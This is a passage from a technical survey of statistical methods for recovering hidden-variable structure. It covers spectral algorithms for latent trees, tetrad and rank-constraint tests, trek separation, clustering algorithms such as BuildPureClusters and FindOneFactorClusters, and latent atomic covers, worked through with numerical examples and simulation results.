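Starting from v = (1, 0), the power method produces (0.965, −0.263), (0.949, −0.315) and (0.949, −0.316), then stays the same to three decimals. The corresponding λ is 2.236, so the share of postings on the topic is 1/λ² = 0.2. Undoing the whitening gives (0.6, 0.4), so each word has probability 0.6 in those postings. Subtracting this component and running the method again gives λ = 1.118, a share of 0.8 and a word probability of 0.1. Zwiernik and Smith's formula for the size of a hidden group also gives 0.2 for the share on the topic.

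The result is sensitive to sampling error. With 1,000 postings, the typical error in the frequency of all three words appearing together is about 0.0065. If that frequency came out at 0.050 instead of 0.044 and the pair frequencies stayed the same, the topic's estimated share would drop from 20% to about 13%.

Chang's 1996 proof contains another way to compute the same numbers, which Mossel and Roch (2006) turned into an algorithm in *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*. It uses one table of the second word given the first, and another of the second and third words together given the first, with the third fixed at "present". Multiplying the second table by the inverse of the first table gives a matrix with rows (0.64, −0.24) and (0.09, 0.06). Its eigenvalues, 0.6 and 0.1, are the probabilities that the third word is present in each of the two hidden states, and its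 eigenvectors give the probabilities for the first word.

### Parameters for a whole tree

A large tree needs many such calculations, and each one numbers the hidden states in an arbitrary order, so state 1 of a variable in one triple may be state 2 in the next. Chang avoids this by assuming that each hidden state most often passes unchanged along an edge. Mossel and Roch instead compute many edges from one reference leaf, which keeps the numbering consistent. Errors would build up over long paths from that leaf, so they cut the tree into subtrees, each close to its own reference leaf, and compute the connecting edges afterwards.

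The eigenvalue method also fails to determine unique eigenvectors when the chosen value of the third variable has the same probability in two hidden states, because two eigenvalues are then equal. Weighting all the values of that variable with random numbers makes the eigenvalues distinct with high probability.

Huang and colleagues' algorithm estimates parameters while it builds the tree. When recursive grouping finds siblings, the algorithm decomposes the tensor of three siblings, or of two siblings and the nearest other variable. It reuses the singular values from the distance calculation for whitening, and reorders the hidden states when it merges neighbouring groups. EM, by contrast, updates the parameters of the entire tree together, so it can't start until the tree's structure is fixed.

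### Predicting without the hidden parameters

*A Spectral Algorithm for Latent Tree Graphical Models* (Parikh, Song and Xing, 2011) shows how to compute the probability of a set of observations without estimating the model's parameters. This probability can be written as a chain of matrix multiplications running up the tree. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two neighbours in the chain leaves the result unchanged. With suitable choices of these matrices, the factors can be regrouped so that each depends only on probability tables of at most three observed variables, which can be estimated directly from data. The inserted matrices come from the singular vectors of probability tables for pairs of observed variables.

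The method needs a known tree and at least as many observed states as hidden ones. It requires no starting point and can't get stuck in a local optimum, but its estimates can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The sample size proven to be sufficient grows exponentially with the length of the longest chain of hidden variables, which Parikh and colleagues believe is a weakness of the proof.

Parikh and colleagues tested the spectral method on four tree shapes, with six states per observed variable and two per hidden variable, using 200 to 750,000 samples. EM was more accurate on small samples. On the largest ones, the spectral method beat a high-precision version of EM on two trees, matched it on one and lost on one, while running orders of magnitude faster. Its error did not appear to grow exponentially with the length of the chain. When hidden and observed variables both had two states,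 it clearly beat Mossel and Roch's algorithm at nearly all sample sizes, which Parikh and colleagues attribute to the spectral method not having to recover the probability tables for the hidden variables.

*A Spectral Algorithm for Latent Junction Trees* (2012) extends the approach to graphs with loops, and *Kernel Embeddings of Latent Tree Graphical Models*, by Song, Parikh and Xing, extends it to non-Gaussian continuous variables.

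### Spectral neighbour joining

Singular values can also summarise a table of similarities between many variables. In *Spectral neighbor joining for reconstruction of latent tree models*, Jaffe, Amsel and colleagues (2020) convert each distance d into an affinity e^(−d), which multiplies along paths. For Gaussian or binary variables, this affinity is the absolute correlation.

Suppose one edge separates a group of observed variables from all the others. Every path out of the group crosses that edge, so the affinity between a variable inside and a variable outside is the product of one number for each, and the table of these affinities has rank one. The converse also holds in binary trees with all observed variables at the tips. In these trees, the table's second-largest singular value is therefore zero exactly when one edge separates the group from the rest. In the original four-variable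 example, this value is 0 for the group {1, 2} and about 0.27 for {1, 3} or {1, 4}.

Spectral neighbour joining repeatedly merges the two groups of observed variables for which the matrix of affinities between their union and the remaining variables has the lowest second singular value. Jaffe and colleagues show that, for exact affinities, the square of this value equals a sum of squared quartet tests multiplied by a factor that depends on the largest singular value. The method therefore combines all the quartets relevant to a merge without listing them.

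For the Jukes–Cantor model with m tips, a sample size on the order of m² log m is proven to suffice if the affinity along every edge is above about 0.71. Ancestors in a balanced tree of binary variables become easy to estimate at the same threshold. With weaker edges, the exponent of m rises, reaching 4 at an affinity of 0.5.

The guarantee compares well with Atteson's for ordinary neighbour joining when the tree is long. For a chain of 512 observed variables with affinity 0.85 along every edge, Atteson's condition requires the error in the affinity between the two ends to be at most about 10⁻³⁶, while the spectral condition requires the largest singular value of the error matrix to be at most 0.085.

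In one simulated tree of 512 tips, with 500 samples and a 10% chance of change along each edge, the spectral score completely separated true siblings from other pairs in the first round. The scores of ordinary neighbour joining overlapped substantially. Jaffe and colleagues then compared the methods on trees with edge affinities of 0.85 and 0.9, averaging over five trials:

- On chains of 512 tips, the spectral method was much more accurate than neighbour joining. Its lead was smaller on balanced trees of the same size.
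- On balanced trees of 128 tips, both methods beat recursive grouping.
- On chains of 128 tips with the weaker edges, recursive grouping beat neighbour joining but not the spectral method.
- On random trees from a standard model of ancestry, the spectral method had a slight lead with strong edges and none with weaker ones.

### Splitting from the top down

Aizenbud, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Top-Down Recovery of Latent Tree Models*, instead work top-down, dividing the variables before building any tree. They treat the affinities as weights in a network that links every pair of observed variables. They use these weights to form the Laplacian, a matrix with each variable's total weight on the diagonal and the negatives of the pairwise weights elsewhere. They then split the variables by the sign of their entries in the Fiedler vector, the Laplacian's eigenvector with the second-smallest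 eigenvalue.

For the four-variable example, the entries are proportional to 0.63, 0.80, −0.43 and −1, so their signs separate variables 1 and 2 from 3 and 4. Aizenbud and colleagues prove that with exact affinities the split always corresponds to an edge of a binary tree. The algorithm keeps dividing the parts until they are small, and any other method can then build a tree for each. To join two finished trees, it tests each edge as the place to attach the other tree and chooses the edge that comes closest to the rank-one pattern.

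The main benefit of splitting the variables is speed. On simulated trees with 2,000 tips and 8,000 samples, RAxML, a popular maximum likelihood program, took over five and a half hours. Splitting the variables into parts of at most 128 and running RAxML on each took about 21 minutes, with similar accuracy. Ordinary neighbour joining became faster and more accurate when applied in this way. Smaller parts save more time but make the joins less reliable, because each join is based on fewer affinities.

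The proven bounds on sample size are much larger. For a balanced tree with m tips whose edges all have affinity 0.8, the bound grows roughly as m^3.3, which is about 70 billion samples for 2,000 tips, ignoring constants. The proof for the splitting step also assumes that all tips are equally far from the root, which the proof for the joining step doesn't require.

### When the tables lack full rank

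Most of these guarantees assume that the tables linking neighbouring hidden variables have full rank. Mossel and Roch show that without this assumption, learning can be as hard as the noisy parity problem. In that problem, each sample consists of n random bits and a label for whether an unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones, but a fixed share of the labels are wrong. The task is to predict the correct label for new bits, and researchers conjecture that no efficient algorithm can do this for every error rate below one half.

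A hidden Markov model with four hidden states can generate noisy parity data. At each step, the hidden state records the current bit and the parity so far of the bits in the subset. Each observed variable shows only the current bit, except the last, which shows the final parity with noise. An efficient algorithm for learning all such models would therefore solve noisy parity. The shape of the tree is known, so the difficulty lies entirely in learning the conditional probability tables.

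The next hidden state depends on the parity so far but not on the current bit, so the four rows of each transition table form two identical pairs, and the table has rank 2 and determinant zero. Statistics of pairs and triples do not help here. If the subset has 20 bits, any 20 of the 21 relevant observed variables are mutually independent, and dependence appears only in the joint table of all 21, which has about two million cells.

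The problem does not arise when the hidden variables have two states, because a two-by-two table has determinant zero only when its rows are equal, which makes the variables independent. For more states, Mossel and Roch prove that an efficient algorithm exists if every determinant stays above a fixed positive limit or, for hidden Markov models, if the determinants shrink no faster than some power of 1/n. A nonzero determinant alone is not enough, because mixing a small amount of the identity matrix into each table of the parity model makes the determinants nonzero but leaves the data indistinguishable from the original model's data until the sample is very large.

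## Tetrad and rank constraints

Tetrad and rank constraints are equalities among correlations that follow from the shape of the hidden structure, regardless of the edge strengths. An analyst can test each one separately, and many also apply to non-tree structures.

### From four correlations to a determinant

In the four-variable example with inner edge 0.5, the products ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ and ρ₁₄ρ₂₃ both equal 0.0756. This equality is a tetrad constraint.

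The constraint is also a statement about a determinant. With variables 1 and 2 as rows and 3 and 4 as columns, the correlations are:

| | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.21 |

The determinant is 0.0756 − 0.0756 = 0. The block has rank 1 because its second row is 0.875 times the first. This factor is 0.7/0.8, the ratio of the two variables' correlations with h1, because they depend on variables 3 and 4 only through h1.

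Pairing 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 gives a different block:

| | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.315 | 0.54 |

Its determinant is 0.3024 − 0.0756 = 0.2268, so it has rank 2. The block {1,4} by {2,3} has the same determinant, so the quartet's pairing is the only one whose block has rank 1. In a star, all three blocks have rank 1. If none of the three blocks has rank 1, no tree fits the four variables.

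Taking minus the logarithm of both sides of the tetrad gives d(1,3) + d(2,4) = d(1,4) + d(2,3), which is the equality in the four-point condition. The tetrad also depends on the signs of the correlations, which the distances ignore. If ρ₁₄ were −0.24 and the other correlations stayed the same, the distances would still satisfy the equality, but the determinant would be 0.1512 instead of 0.

### Treks and trek separation

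In a tree, a single path connects any two variables. *Trek Separation for Gaussian Graphical Models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2010) uses treks to handle other graphs. It considers directed acyclic graphs in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent Gaussian noise. A trek from i to j is a pair of directed paths that start at the same variable, the top, and end at i and j. Either path may have no edges, so a directed path from i to j is also a trek. A route on which two arrows meet head to head is not a trek, because two causes of the same variable need not be correlated.

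The covariance of two variables is a sum over the treks between them:

σᵢⱼ = Σ (noise variance of the top) × (product of the edge weights)

Suppose all arrows in the example point away from h1. The noise in h2 then has variance 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. Two treks connect variables 3 and 4. The trek with h2 at the top contributes 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.405. The other has h1 at the top, passes through h2 on both sides, and contributes 0.5² × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.135. They sum to 0.54, which matches the path rule.

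A pair of sets (C_A, C_B) trek-separates A from B if, on every trek from a variable in A to one in B, the path to A contains a member of C_A or the path to B contains a member of C_B. Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma prove that

rank Σ(A,B) ≤ min ( |C_A| + |C_B| )

where Σ(A,B) is the cross-covariance matrix and the minimum runs over all separating pairs. The two sides are equal except at special parameter values. In the example, every trek from {1,2} to {3,4} has h1 on its first path, so C_A = {h1} with C_B empty is enough and the rank is 1.

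The theorem needs two sets because a single variable may have to count twice. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent causes of c, s₁ also affects a₁, s₂ also affects b₁, and c affects a₂ and b₂. Every trek from {a₁, a₂} to {b₁, b₂} passes through c. But the trek from a₁ to b₂ contains c only on the b₂ side, and the trek from a₂ to b₁ contains it only on the a₂ side. So c has to be in both sets, and the rank is 2. A rank of 2 therefore doesn't always mean two separating variables.

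*Calculation of Entailed Rank Constraints in Partially Non-Linear and Cyclic Models* (2013) extends this type of result to cyclic graphs and to models with some nonlinear relations.

### Detecting a separator that nobody measured

Conditional independence is a special case of a rank constraint. For Gaussian variables, A and B are independent given C exactly when the covariance matrix with rows A ∪ C and columns B ∪ C has rank |C|. Testing this requires measuring the variables in C, because they appear in the matrix. For example, checking that h1 separates 1 from 2 would require the correlations 0.8 and 0.7, which involve h1.

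Tests find no conditional independence among the four measured variables. For example, 1 and 3 still have a partial correlation of 0.23 given 2. An algorithm that relies on such tests would therefore connect all six pairs directly. But the block of measured correlations between {1,2} and {3,4} has rank 1, which shows that a single variable separates the two pairs. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023) use this contrast as their main argument for rank tests in *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables*.

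Rank gives the size of the separator but not its place in the graph, and the separator could be a measured variable. Silva, Scheines and colleagues (2006) prove in *Learning the Structure of Linear Latent Variable Models* that if all three tetrad constraints hold among four correlated variables, some variable separates the four from one another. If no measured variable does so, the separator is latent.

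Inferring a graph from ranks requires rank faithfulness, the assumption that every rank constraint in the data comes from the graph. Suppose two independent latent variables both affect four observed ones, with weights a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄. The determinant of the block {1,2} by {3,4} is

(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁) · (a₃b₄ − a₄b₃)

The determinant is zero if variables 1 and 2 depend on the two latent variables in the same proportion, although the graph generically implies rank 2. Exact proportionality has probability zero if the weights come from a continuous distribution, but near-proportionality has positive probability. With weights a = (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6) on one latent variable and b = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5) on the other, the determinant is 0.0011, which is too small to distinguish from zero with a sample of a few thousand.

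### Testing the constraints on a sample

John Wishart derived a test for tetrads in 1928. It divides the difference between the two products by its standard error, which for the block {1,2} by {3,4} in a large sample of size n is about

√( (D₁₂ · D₃₄ − D) / n )

Here D is the determinant of the correlation matrix of all four variables, and D₁₂ and D₃₄ are the determinants for each pair. With 1,000 samples, the standard error for the true split in the example is 0.0086. For the false split {1,3} by {2,4}, the same formula gives a standard error of 0.020. The difference for this split, 0.2268, is about 11 times its standard error, so the test easily rejects the split.

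Larger blocks require canonical correlations. The first is the highest correlation between any weighted sum of the variables in one set and any weighted sum of those in the other. Each later one is the highest that remains for sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The number of nonzero canonical correlations is the rank. If the sets have p and q variables and αᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation in the sample, the statistic for the hypothesis that the rank is at most r is

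−( n − (p + q + 3)/2 ) · Σᵢ₌ᵣ₊₁ᵐⁱⁿ⁽ᵖ,𐞥⁾ log(1 − αᵢ²)

If the rank is exactly r, this approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (p − r)(q − r) degrees of freedom.

The sum leaves out the first r correlations because the hypothesis allows them to be nonzero. *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* (2022) prints the sum starting at 1, which would make the test reject true hypotheses. For the true split in the example, the first canonical correlation is 0.39. With 1,000 samples it would add 164 to the statistic, while the 5% cutoff is 3.84.

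*Permutation-Based Rank Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Dong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) starts the sum at the right place but incorrectly gives the degrees of freedom as (p − r + 1)(q − r + 1). When r = 0, this is a test of independence, which sets p × q correlations to zero, so it must have pq degrees of freedom, not (p + 1)(q + 1).

In both tests, failure to reject the null hypothesis counts as evidence for a hidden separator. A sample too small to reveal the true rank will therefore make the number of separators look too small.

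Weak loadings have the same effect, where a loading is the strength of the edge from a latent variable to an observed one. For a false split, the two products differ by

λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄ · (1 − ρ²)

where the λs are the loadings and ρ is the correlation between h1 and h2. Halving every loading in the example divides the difference by 16, to 0.014, but the standard error only falls to 0.0065. The difference is then about two standard errors instead of 11. Strongly correlated latent variables also cause trouble, since raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the difference to 0.057.

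### Ordinal and discretised data

Questionnaires often offer a few ordered answers, such as "disagree", "neutral" and "agree". Researchers usually code them as 1, 2 and 3, but 1, 2 and 2.1 would also preserve the order and give different correlations.

This does more harm in some blocks than in others. If a survey records only whether each Gaussian variable is above its median, a correlation ρ becomes (2/π) · arcsin ρ. The two equal products in the example become 0.0316 and 0.0315. The tetrad constraint still nearly holds because all of a variable's correlations shrink by nearly the same factor. The error grows with stronger correlations. With an inner edge of 0.9, the products are 0.111 and 0.109.

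Median splits distort conditional-independence tests more. Suppose h1 were measured and also split at its median. Its correlations with variables 1 and 2 would shrink, but its correlation with itself would stay at 1. The determinant of the block {1,h1} by {2,h1} would rise from 0 to 0.087, and a test would wrongly reject the independence of 1 and 2 given h1.

Silva and colleagues treated ordered survey answers as Gaussian, citing earlier work that found little loss from doing so. Dong, Ng and colleagues give an example in which coding such answers as numbers changes the rank of a block from 1 to 3, even with unlimited data.

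One remedy is to assume a Gaussian variable behind each answer and estimate the correlations between these variables by maximum likelihood. But these estimates are noisier than ordinary correlations, so when they are used in the canonical-correlation test, the chi-square distribution no longer applies and the test rejects nearly every hypothesis.

Dong, Ng and colleagues replace the chi-square distribution with one built by shuffling the data:

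1. Estimate the underlying correlations and compute the canonical weights.
2. Compute the statistic from the canonical correlations beyond the r-th.
3. Shuffle the order of the respondents for one set of variables, re-estimate the correlations between the sets, and compute the statistic again with the same weights.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times. The p-value is the share of shuffled statistics at least as large as the original.

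This works because, if the rank is at most r, the weighted sums beyond the r-th pair are independent across the two sets. Shuffling makes them independent, as the hypothesis requires.

The simulations ran 3,000 trials per setting and included some variables with only three categories. The new test wrongly rejected true hypotheses at close to the intended rate of 5%, while the canonical-correlation test failed badly with either numerical codes or estimated correlations. The study also used the tests inside the PC algorithm, which builds a graph from conditional independences, and measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of true edges found with the share of found edges that are true. When the sample size increased from 500 to 2,000, the new test's score rose from 0.84 to 0.96, while the score of a standard partial-correlation test fell from 0.81 to 0.78.

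The method still relies on the Gaussian assumption. If the shape of the underlying distribution is unknown, the cut points and correlations may be impossible to recover.

A second remedy applies when researchers already know which questions measure which latent variable. *DAG-CLIP* (Zhang, Chen and Moustaki, 2026) then learns only the links among the latent variables, without rank tests. It fits a model that specifies the probability of each answer given its latent variable. Computing the full likelihood would require integrating over all the latent variables, so the method uses the likelihoods of pairs of questions, which require integrating over at most two. It first removes most of the false links with a penalty on the number of links, then removes the rest one at a time. In simulations, it beat methods that first estimated the latent variables' values or correlations and then applied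 a standard search.

### Grouping observed variables by their latent parents

Silva and colleagues use tetrads to learn models with a single layer of observed variables below the latent ones. The latent variables may affect one another in any pattern without cycles. The method assumes that all relations are linear, that observed variables do not affect latent ones, and that no dependence disappears through exact cancellation.

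Without the tree assumption, the correlations in the four-variable example have more than one explanation. Variables 1 to 4 could all be children of h2, with correlations to it of 0.4, 0.35, 0.9 and 0.6. This model reproduces every correlation except the one between 1 and 2, which it puts at 0.14 instead of 0.56. A direct link between 1 and 2 could supply the missing 0.42. The tetrad constraint also holds in this model, so we cannot tell from the data whether h1 exists.

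A third child of h1 provides the missing evidence. Suppose variable 5 also hangs from h1, with correlation 0.6. For variables 1, 2, 5 and 3, all three products are then equal:

ρ₁₂ρ₃₅ = ρ₁₅ρ₂₃ = ρ₁₃ρ₂₅ = 0.1512

A direct link between variables 1 and 2 would change the first product but not the others. Each latent variable therefore needs at least three pure observed children, where "pure" here means having no other latent parent and no direct links to other observed variables.

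The method also has to decide when two observed variables, x₁ and y₁, have different latent parents. Its simplest rule uses two more variables on each side and three conditions:

- All three tetrads hold for x₁, x₂, x₃ and y₁.
- All three tetrads hold for x₁, y₁, y₂ and y₃.
- The products σ(x₁,x₂) · σ(y₁,y₂) and σ(x₁,y₂) · σ(x₂,y₁) are not equal.

If x₁ and y₁ shared a latent parent, the first two conditions would imply that this parent separates {x₁, y₁} from {x₂, y₂}, so the two products in the third condition would have to be equal. Two further rules, which also use six variables, cover other cases.

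The algorithm, BuildPureClusters, works as follows:

1. Connect all pairs of observed variables, then disconnect those that are uncorrelated, either on their own or given a third observed variable.
2. Disconnect every pair that one of the rules shows to have no common latent parent.
3. Add a latent variable above each group in which all pairs are still connected.
4. Remove any observed variable that belongs to several groups, and one of each pair that may have a direct link.
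5. Check that any three children of a latent variable satisfy all three tetrads with any fourth variable, and remove a variable where they don't.
6. Remove latent variables with fewer than three children.

In an example with two latent and 12 observed variables, the rules leave two groups of seven that share two members. The algorithm removes the two shared variables and one other, and returns groups of five and four.

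With exact correlations, each latent variable in the output corresponds to a different true latent variable, which separates the children assigned to it from all the other variables kept. This guarantee does not require solving the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of removals would leave every latent variable with three pure children. Stopping the search early may lose variables without making the remaining groups wrong.

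The groups can then be used to test independence among the latent variables. To test whether L₁ and L₂ are independent given L₃, one forms a block with a child of L₁ and a child of L₃ as rows, and a child of L₂ and a different child of L₃ as columns. If L₁ and L₂ are independent given L₃, this block has rank 1. These tests identify the graph of the latent variables up to Markov equivalence.

### Thousands of tests at once

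With 30 observed variables, there are 82,215 tetrad constraints, three for each set of four variables. If all 30 were pure children of one latent variable, every constraint would hold, but tests at the 5% level would reject about 4,100 of them.

Such errors can easily split a true group. Silva and colleagues consider a latent variable with ten pure children. There are 210 ways to choose six of them, and a single false rejection in any of these sets can satisfy the rule's third condition and separate two siblings. To prevent this, their practical version first looks for groups of three variables that can be separated from each other. It requires the rule to hold for every way of matching variables between the two groups.

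They also found that testing every tetrad in the fifth step worked poorly, even with a standard correction for multiple tests. When there were few variables, it discarded too many of them, and when there were many, it discarded too few of the impure ones. Instead, they repeatedly remove the variable whose absence most improves the fit of the whole model, until the model passes a chi-square test.

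### Results on simulated data

Silva and colleagues compared BuildPureClusters with factor analysis and FindHidden, an algorithm that adds latent variables above densely connected groups when this improves BIC. They combined three latent structures with three arrangements of observed variables and drew ten datasets of each size from each model. The table gives average errors for the structure with four latent variables, at 1,000 samples. It reports surplus latent variables as a percentage of the true number of latent variables, and misattached variables as a percentage of all observed variables.

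| Observed children per latent variable | Error | BuildPureClusters | Factor analysis | FindHidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, all pure | Surplus latent variables | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| | Misattached variables | 1% | 30% | 3% |
| 5, of which 2 impure | Surplus latent variables | 2% | 38% | 5% |
| | Misattached variables | 1% | 68% | 15% |
| 6, of which 3 impure | Surplus latent variables | 0% | 72% | 8% |
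| | Misattached variables | 0% | 77% | 8% |

Factor analysis tends to explain impure variables by adding factors, while BuildPureClusters can discard these variables. The scoring somewhat favours BuildPureClusters because discarding a usable variable carries no penalty. Across all 27 combinations of model and sample size, it missed at most 17% of the latent variables on average and misattached at most 6% of the observed ones.

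Finding the links among the latent variables took more data. With four latent variables, each with five children, the search that followed BuildPureClusters added no false links in three of ten datasets at 200 samples, seven at 1,000 and eight at 10,000. All the simulated edge weights were between 0.5 and 1.5 in absolute value, so the study did not cover very weak loadings.

### FindOneFactorClusters

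Erich Kummerfeld and Joseph Ramsey published FindOneFactorClusters (FOFC) in 2016. *Causal Clustering for 1-Factor Measurement Models on Data with Various Types* (2020) explains that the algorithm starts by looking for pure triples, which are sets of three variables that satisfy all three tetrads with any fourth. It then merges overlapping triples into clusters and outputs the largest first. If variables 1, 2 and 5 are children of h1, the triple {1,2,5} passes, but {1,2,3} fails when the fourth variable is 4.

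For 30 variables, FOFC has 4,060 triples to check, each against the 27 other variables. With m variables, the number of checks grows as m⁴, compared with m⁵ for the rules in BuildPureClusters. The manual for Tetrad, a software package that includes both algorithms, describes FOFC as fast enough for routine use. Tetrad's *FOFC* page lists weaknesses including weak loadings, highly correlated latent variables and data that are far from continuous.

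Neither algorithm can use a variable with two latent parents. *Measuring Latent Causal Structure* (2010) relaxes this by allowing some impure variables in the output, provided each belongs to a set of four that a single latent variable could explain. *Causal Clustering for 2-Factor Measurement Models* (Kummerfeld, Ramsey and colleagues, 2014) looks for clusters of variables that share the same two latent parents. The tetrad constraints within such a cluster generally fail, but every covariance block of three members by three others has rank 2, so its determinant is zero. Each test needs six variables, and the method still requires every latent variable to have observed children, so it cannot handle hierarchies in which some latent variables have only latent children.

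## Hierarchies that are not trees: linear models

If a broad variable affects only narrower latent ones, a method has to learn the hierarchy upwards from the observed data, as recursive grouping does. If variables may also have several parents, the method cannot assume that the hierarchy is a tree.

### What changes with several parents

Suppose two independent latent variables, L1 and L2, both affect four observed variables, and all six have variance 1. The edge weights are:

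| Observed variable | Weight from L1 | Weight from L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Each correlation is now a sum over two paths. For variables 1 and 2, it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.63. Correlations no longer multiply along a single path, so information distances no longer add. The products of correlations for the three ways of pairing the variables are 0.296, 0.240 and 0.302, and no tree can produce three different values. The largest-product rule would put 1 with 4 and 2 with 3, although all four variables have the same parents. Recursive grouping's sibling test would also wrongly reject 1 and 2 as siblings, because Φ is 0.189 when the third variable is 3 and −0.039 when it is 4.

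Rank tests can still determine the number of latent parents if there are at least six children. But the correlations cannot show which parent is which, because two other independent mixtures of L1 and L2 would explain the data equally well. For example, giving variable 1 the weights 0.854 and 0, and variable 2 the weights 0.737 and 0.257, again produces a correlation of 0.63, but variable 1 now has only one parent. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (Ng, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves that if k latent variables share all their parents and children, and have at least k parents or at least k children, then at least k(k − 1)/2 of their edges are redundant in this way.

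### Atomic covers

In 2022, Biwei Huang, Charles Low, Feng Xie, Clark Glymour and Kun Zhang proposed treating such a group as a single unit, which they call a latent atomic cover. As they define it in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints*, a set of k latent variables is an atomic cover if:

- it has at least k + 1 pure children, which are variables with no parents outside the set and may themselves be latent
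- it has at least k + 1 further neighbours, which may be parents or more children
- it does not split into smaller covers that together account for all its pure children.

These numbers come from the size of the matrix used to detect the cover. Its rows are k + 1 pure children, and its columns are k + 1 variables from the other side of the cover. A matrix of this size could have rank k + 1, but the k latent variables between the two sets limit it to k. With only k rows or k columns, the rank could not exceed k in any graph, so a rank of k would not be evidence of a cover. Dong and colleagues give an example in which a latent variable has too few children and the graph implies the same ranks as one with no latent variables, but adding one more child makes the latent variable detectable.

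The condition on further neighbours is sufficient but not necessary, and an appendix to the 2022 paper shows graphs in which k further neighbours are enough. In the original four-variable example, h1 also has too few neighbours. It has three (1, 2 and h2), and a cover of size 1 needs four by definition. The matrix between {1, 2} and {3, 4} still has rank 1, because h2 leads to two observed variables.

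Silva and colleagues' method requires each latent variable to have three observed children, whereas an atomic cover can have none as long as it has enough observed descendants further down.

### Finding covers from the bottom up

The main example in the 2022 paper has 16 observed variables, X1 to X16, and ten latent ones. At the top, L1 is the parent of two pairs, {L2, L3} and {L4, L5}. The rest of the hierarchy is as follows:

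- {L4, L5} has the children X12 to X16.
- {L2, L3} has five latent children, L6 to L10.
- L6 has the children X1 to X3.
- {L7, L8} has the children X4 to X7, of which X4 and X5 depend only on L7.
- {L9, L10} has the children X8 to X11.

The algorithm keeps a set of active variables, which at the start are the 16 observed ones. Beginning with k = 1, it looks for groups of more than k active variables whose cross-covariance matrix with the remaining variables has rank k. It places a cover of k latent variables above each group, replaces the group with that cover in the active set, and returns to k = 1. If it finds no group, it raises k by one. The search runs as follows:

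| Step | k | Groups found | Covers placed above them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | X1–X3; X4 and X5 | L6; L7 |
| 2 | 2 | L7, X6 and X7; X8–X11; X12–X16 | {L7, L8}; {L9, L10}; {L4, L5} |
| 3 | 1 | L4 and L5 | L1 |
| 4 | 2 | L1, L6, L9 and L10 | {L2, L3} |
| 5 | – | too few variables left to test | connects {L7, L8} to {L2, L3} |

In step 2, for example, the matrix between X12, X13 and X14 and the other 13 observed variables has three rows but rank 2. The pair {L7, L8} has four observed children, but the full definition counts X4 and X5 as one because they carry information only about L7. That leaves three, just enough for a cover of size 2.

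From step 3 onwards, the algorithm needs ranks for latent variables, which have no recorded values, so it uses their observed descendants instead. To test L4 and L5, it computes the matrix between X12–X16 and X1–X11. This matrix has five rows and 11 columns but rank 1, because every route between the two sets passes through L1. In step 4, the algorithm can test L6, L9 and L10 against L1, L7 and L8 using seven observed variables on one side and nine on the other. This method requires enough observed descendants. A single child cannot replace a pair of latent variables, because a matrix with one row has rank at most 1.

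The search must find small covers before large ones. X1 and X2 are related to the rest of the data only through L6, so the matrix between {X1, X2, X8} and the remaining variables has rank 2. If the algorithm started with k = 2, it would place a false pair of latent variables above these three. When it finds L6 first, it removes X1 and X2 from the active set.

At each stage the algorithm also tries putting the children of existing covers back in place of the covers, which lets it find variables with parents in more than one cover.

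### Correcting groups and finding edges

Searching in order of size can still produce some false groups. In another of the paper's examples, X9, X10 and X11 are children of three different latent variables, L1, L2 and L3. Their matrix with the other variables has rank 2, so the search places a false pair of latent variables above them. It would have correctly grouped X9 with L4 and L5 under L1 if it had first found the lower pair {L4, L5}, but it could not find that pair before it began testing for rank 2.

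The second phase of the algorithm corrects such mistakes by removing each cover in turn and repeating the search on that cover's children, siblings and grandparents. By then the missing covers are available, and the new groups are provably correct if the ranks are exact.

The third phase looks for edges between covers, using the same rank test as Silva and colleagues. For latent variables A, B and C, the matrix has rows for B and one child of A, and columns for C and another child of A. If the rank is 1, A separates B from C, and the algorithm removes any edge between B and C. If A is a cover of k variables, the test needs k of its children in the rows and another k in the columns, so the theorem requires a cover between two others to have 2k neighbours besides them.

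Most edge directions are still unknown, but the algorithm can infer some of them from colliders. A collider is a variable with two parents that have no edge between them. Suppose D is adjacent to both B and C. The algorithm adds D to the rows of the previous matrix, then to the columns instead. If the rank rises from 1 to 2 in both cases, then B and C are both parents of D. Standard rules then determine any further directions that follow from these.

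### What the algorithm recovers

Given unlimited data and rank faithfulness, the algorithm recovers a simplified version of the true graph up to Markov equivalence, so it identifies the edges and the colliders. The simplification uses two operations, neither of which changes any rank.

The minimal-graph operation merges a cover into its parents if the two have the same size, the cover has no other parents, and either its children or its siblings form a single cover. This can remove a level of a hierarchy. For example, if a broad variable affects a middle one, and the middle one affects only a single narrower latent variable, the middle one can't be detected from the observed data. The same is true of a hidden variable with two neighbours in a tree.

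The skeleton operation adds every missing edge between a cover and its pure children. This is necessary because a different mixture of the latent variables can add or remove such an edge, as in the example with weights 0.854 and 0. The edge's absence in the true graph therefore cannot affect the ranks.

The individual members of a cover therefore remain unknown. In the 16-variable example, the output shows that two latent variables lie above X8 to X11, but not what distinguishes L9 from L10. *How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (2026) applies this limit to interpretation, concluding that a latent variable found in this way is known only through the observed variables it reaches.

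### Simulations of the 2022 algorithm

The authors tested the algorithm on general hierarchies, trees, and measurement models, in which every latent variable has observed children. They drew coefficients with absolute values between 0.5 and 5, and noise variances between 1 and 5. The main measure was the share of groups of observed variables that a method found exactly. With Gaussian noise and 10,000 samples, the results were:

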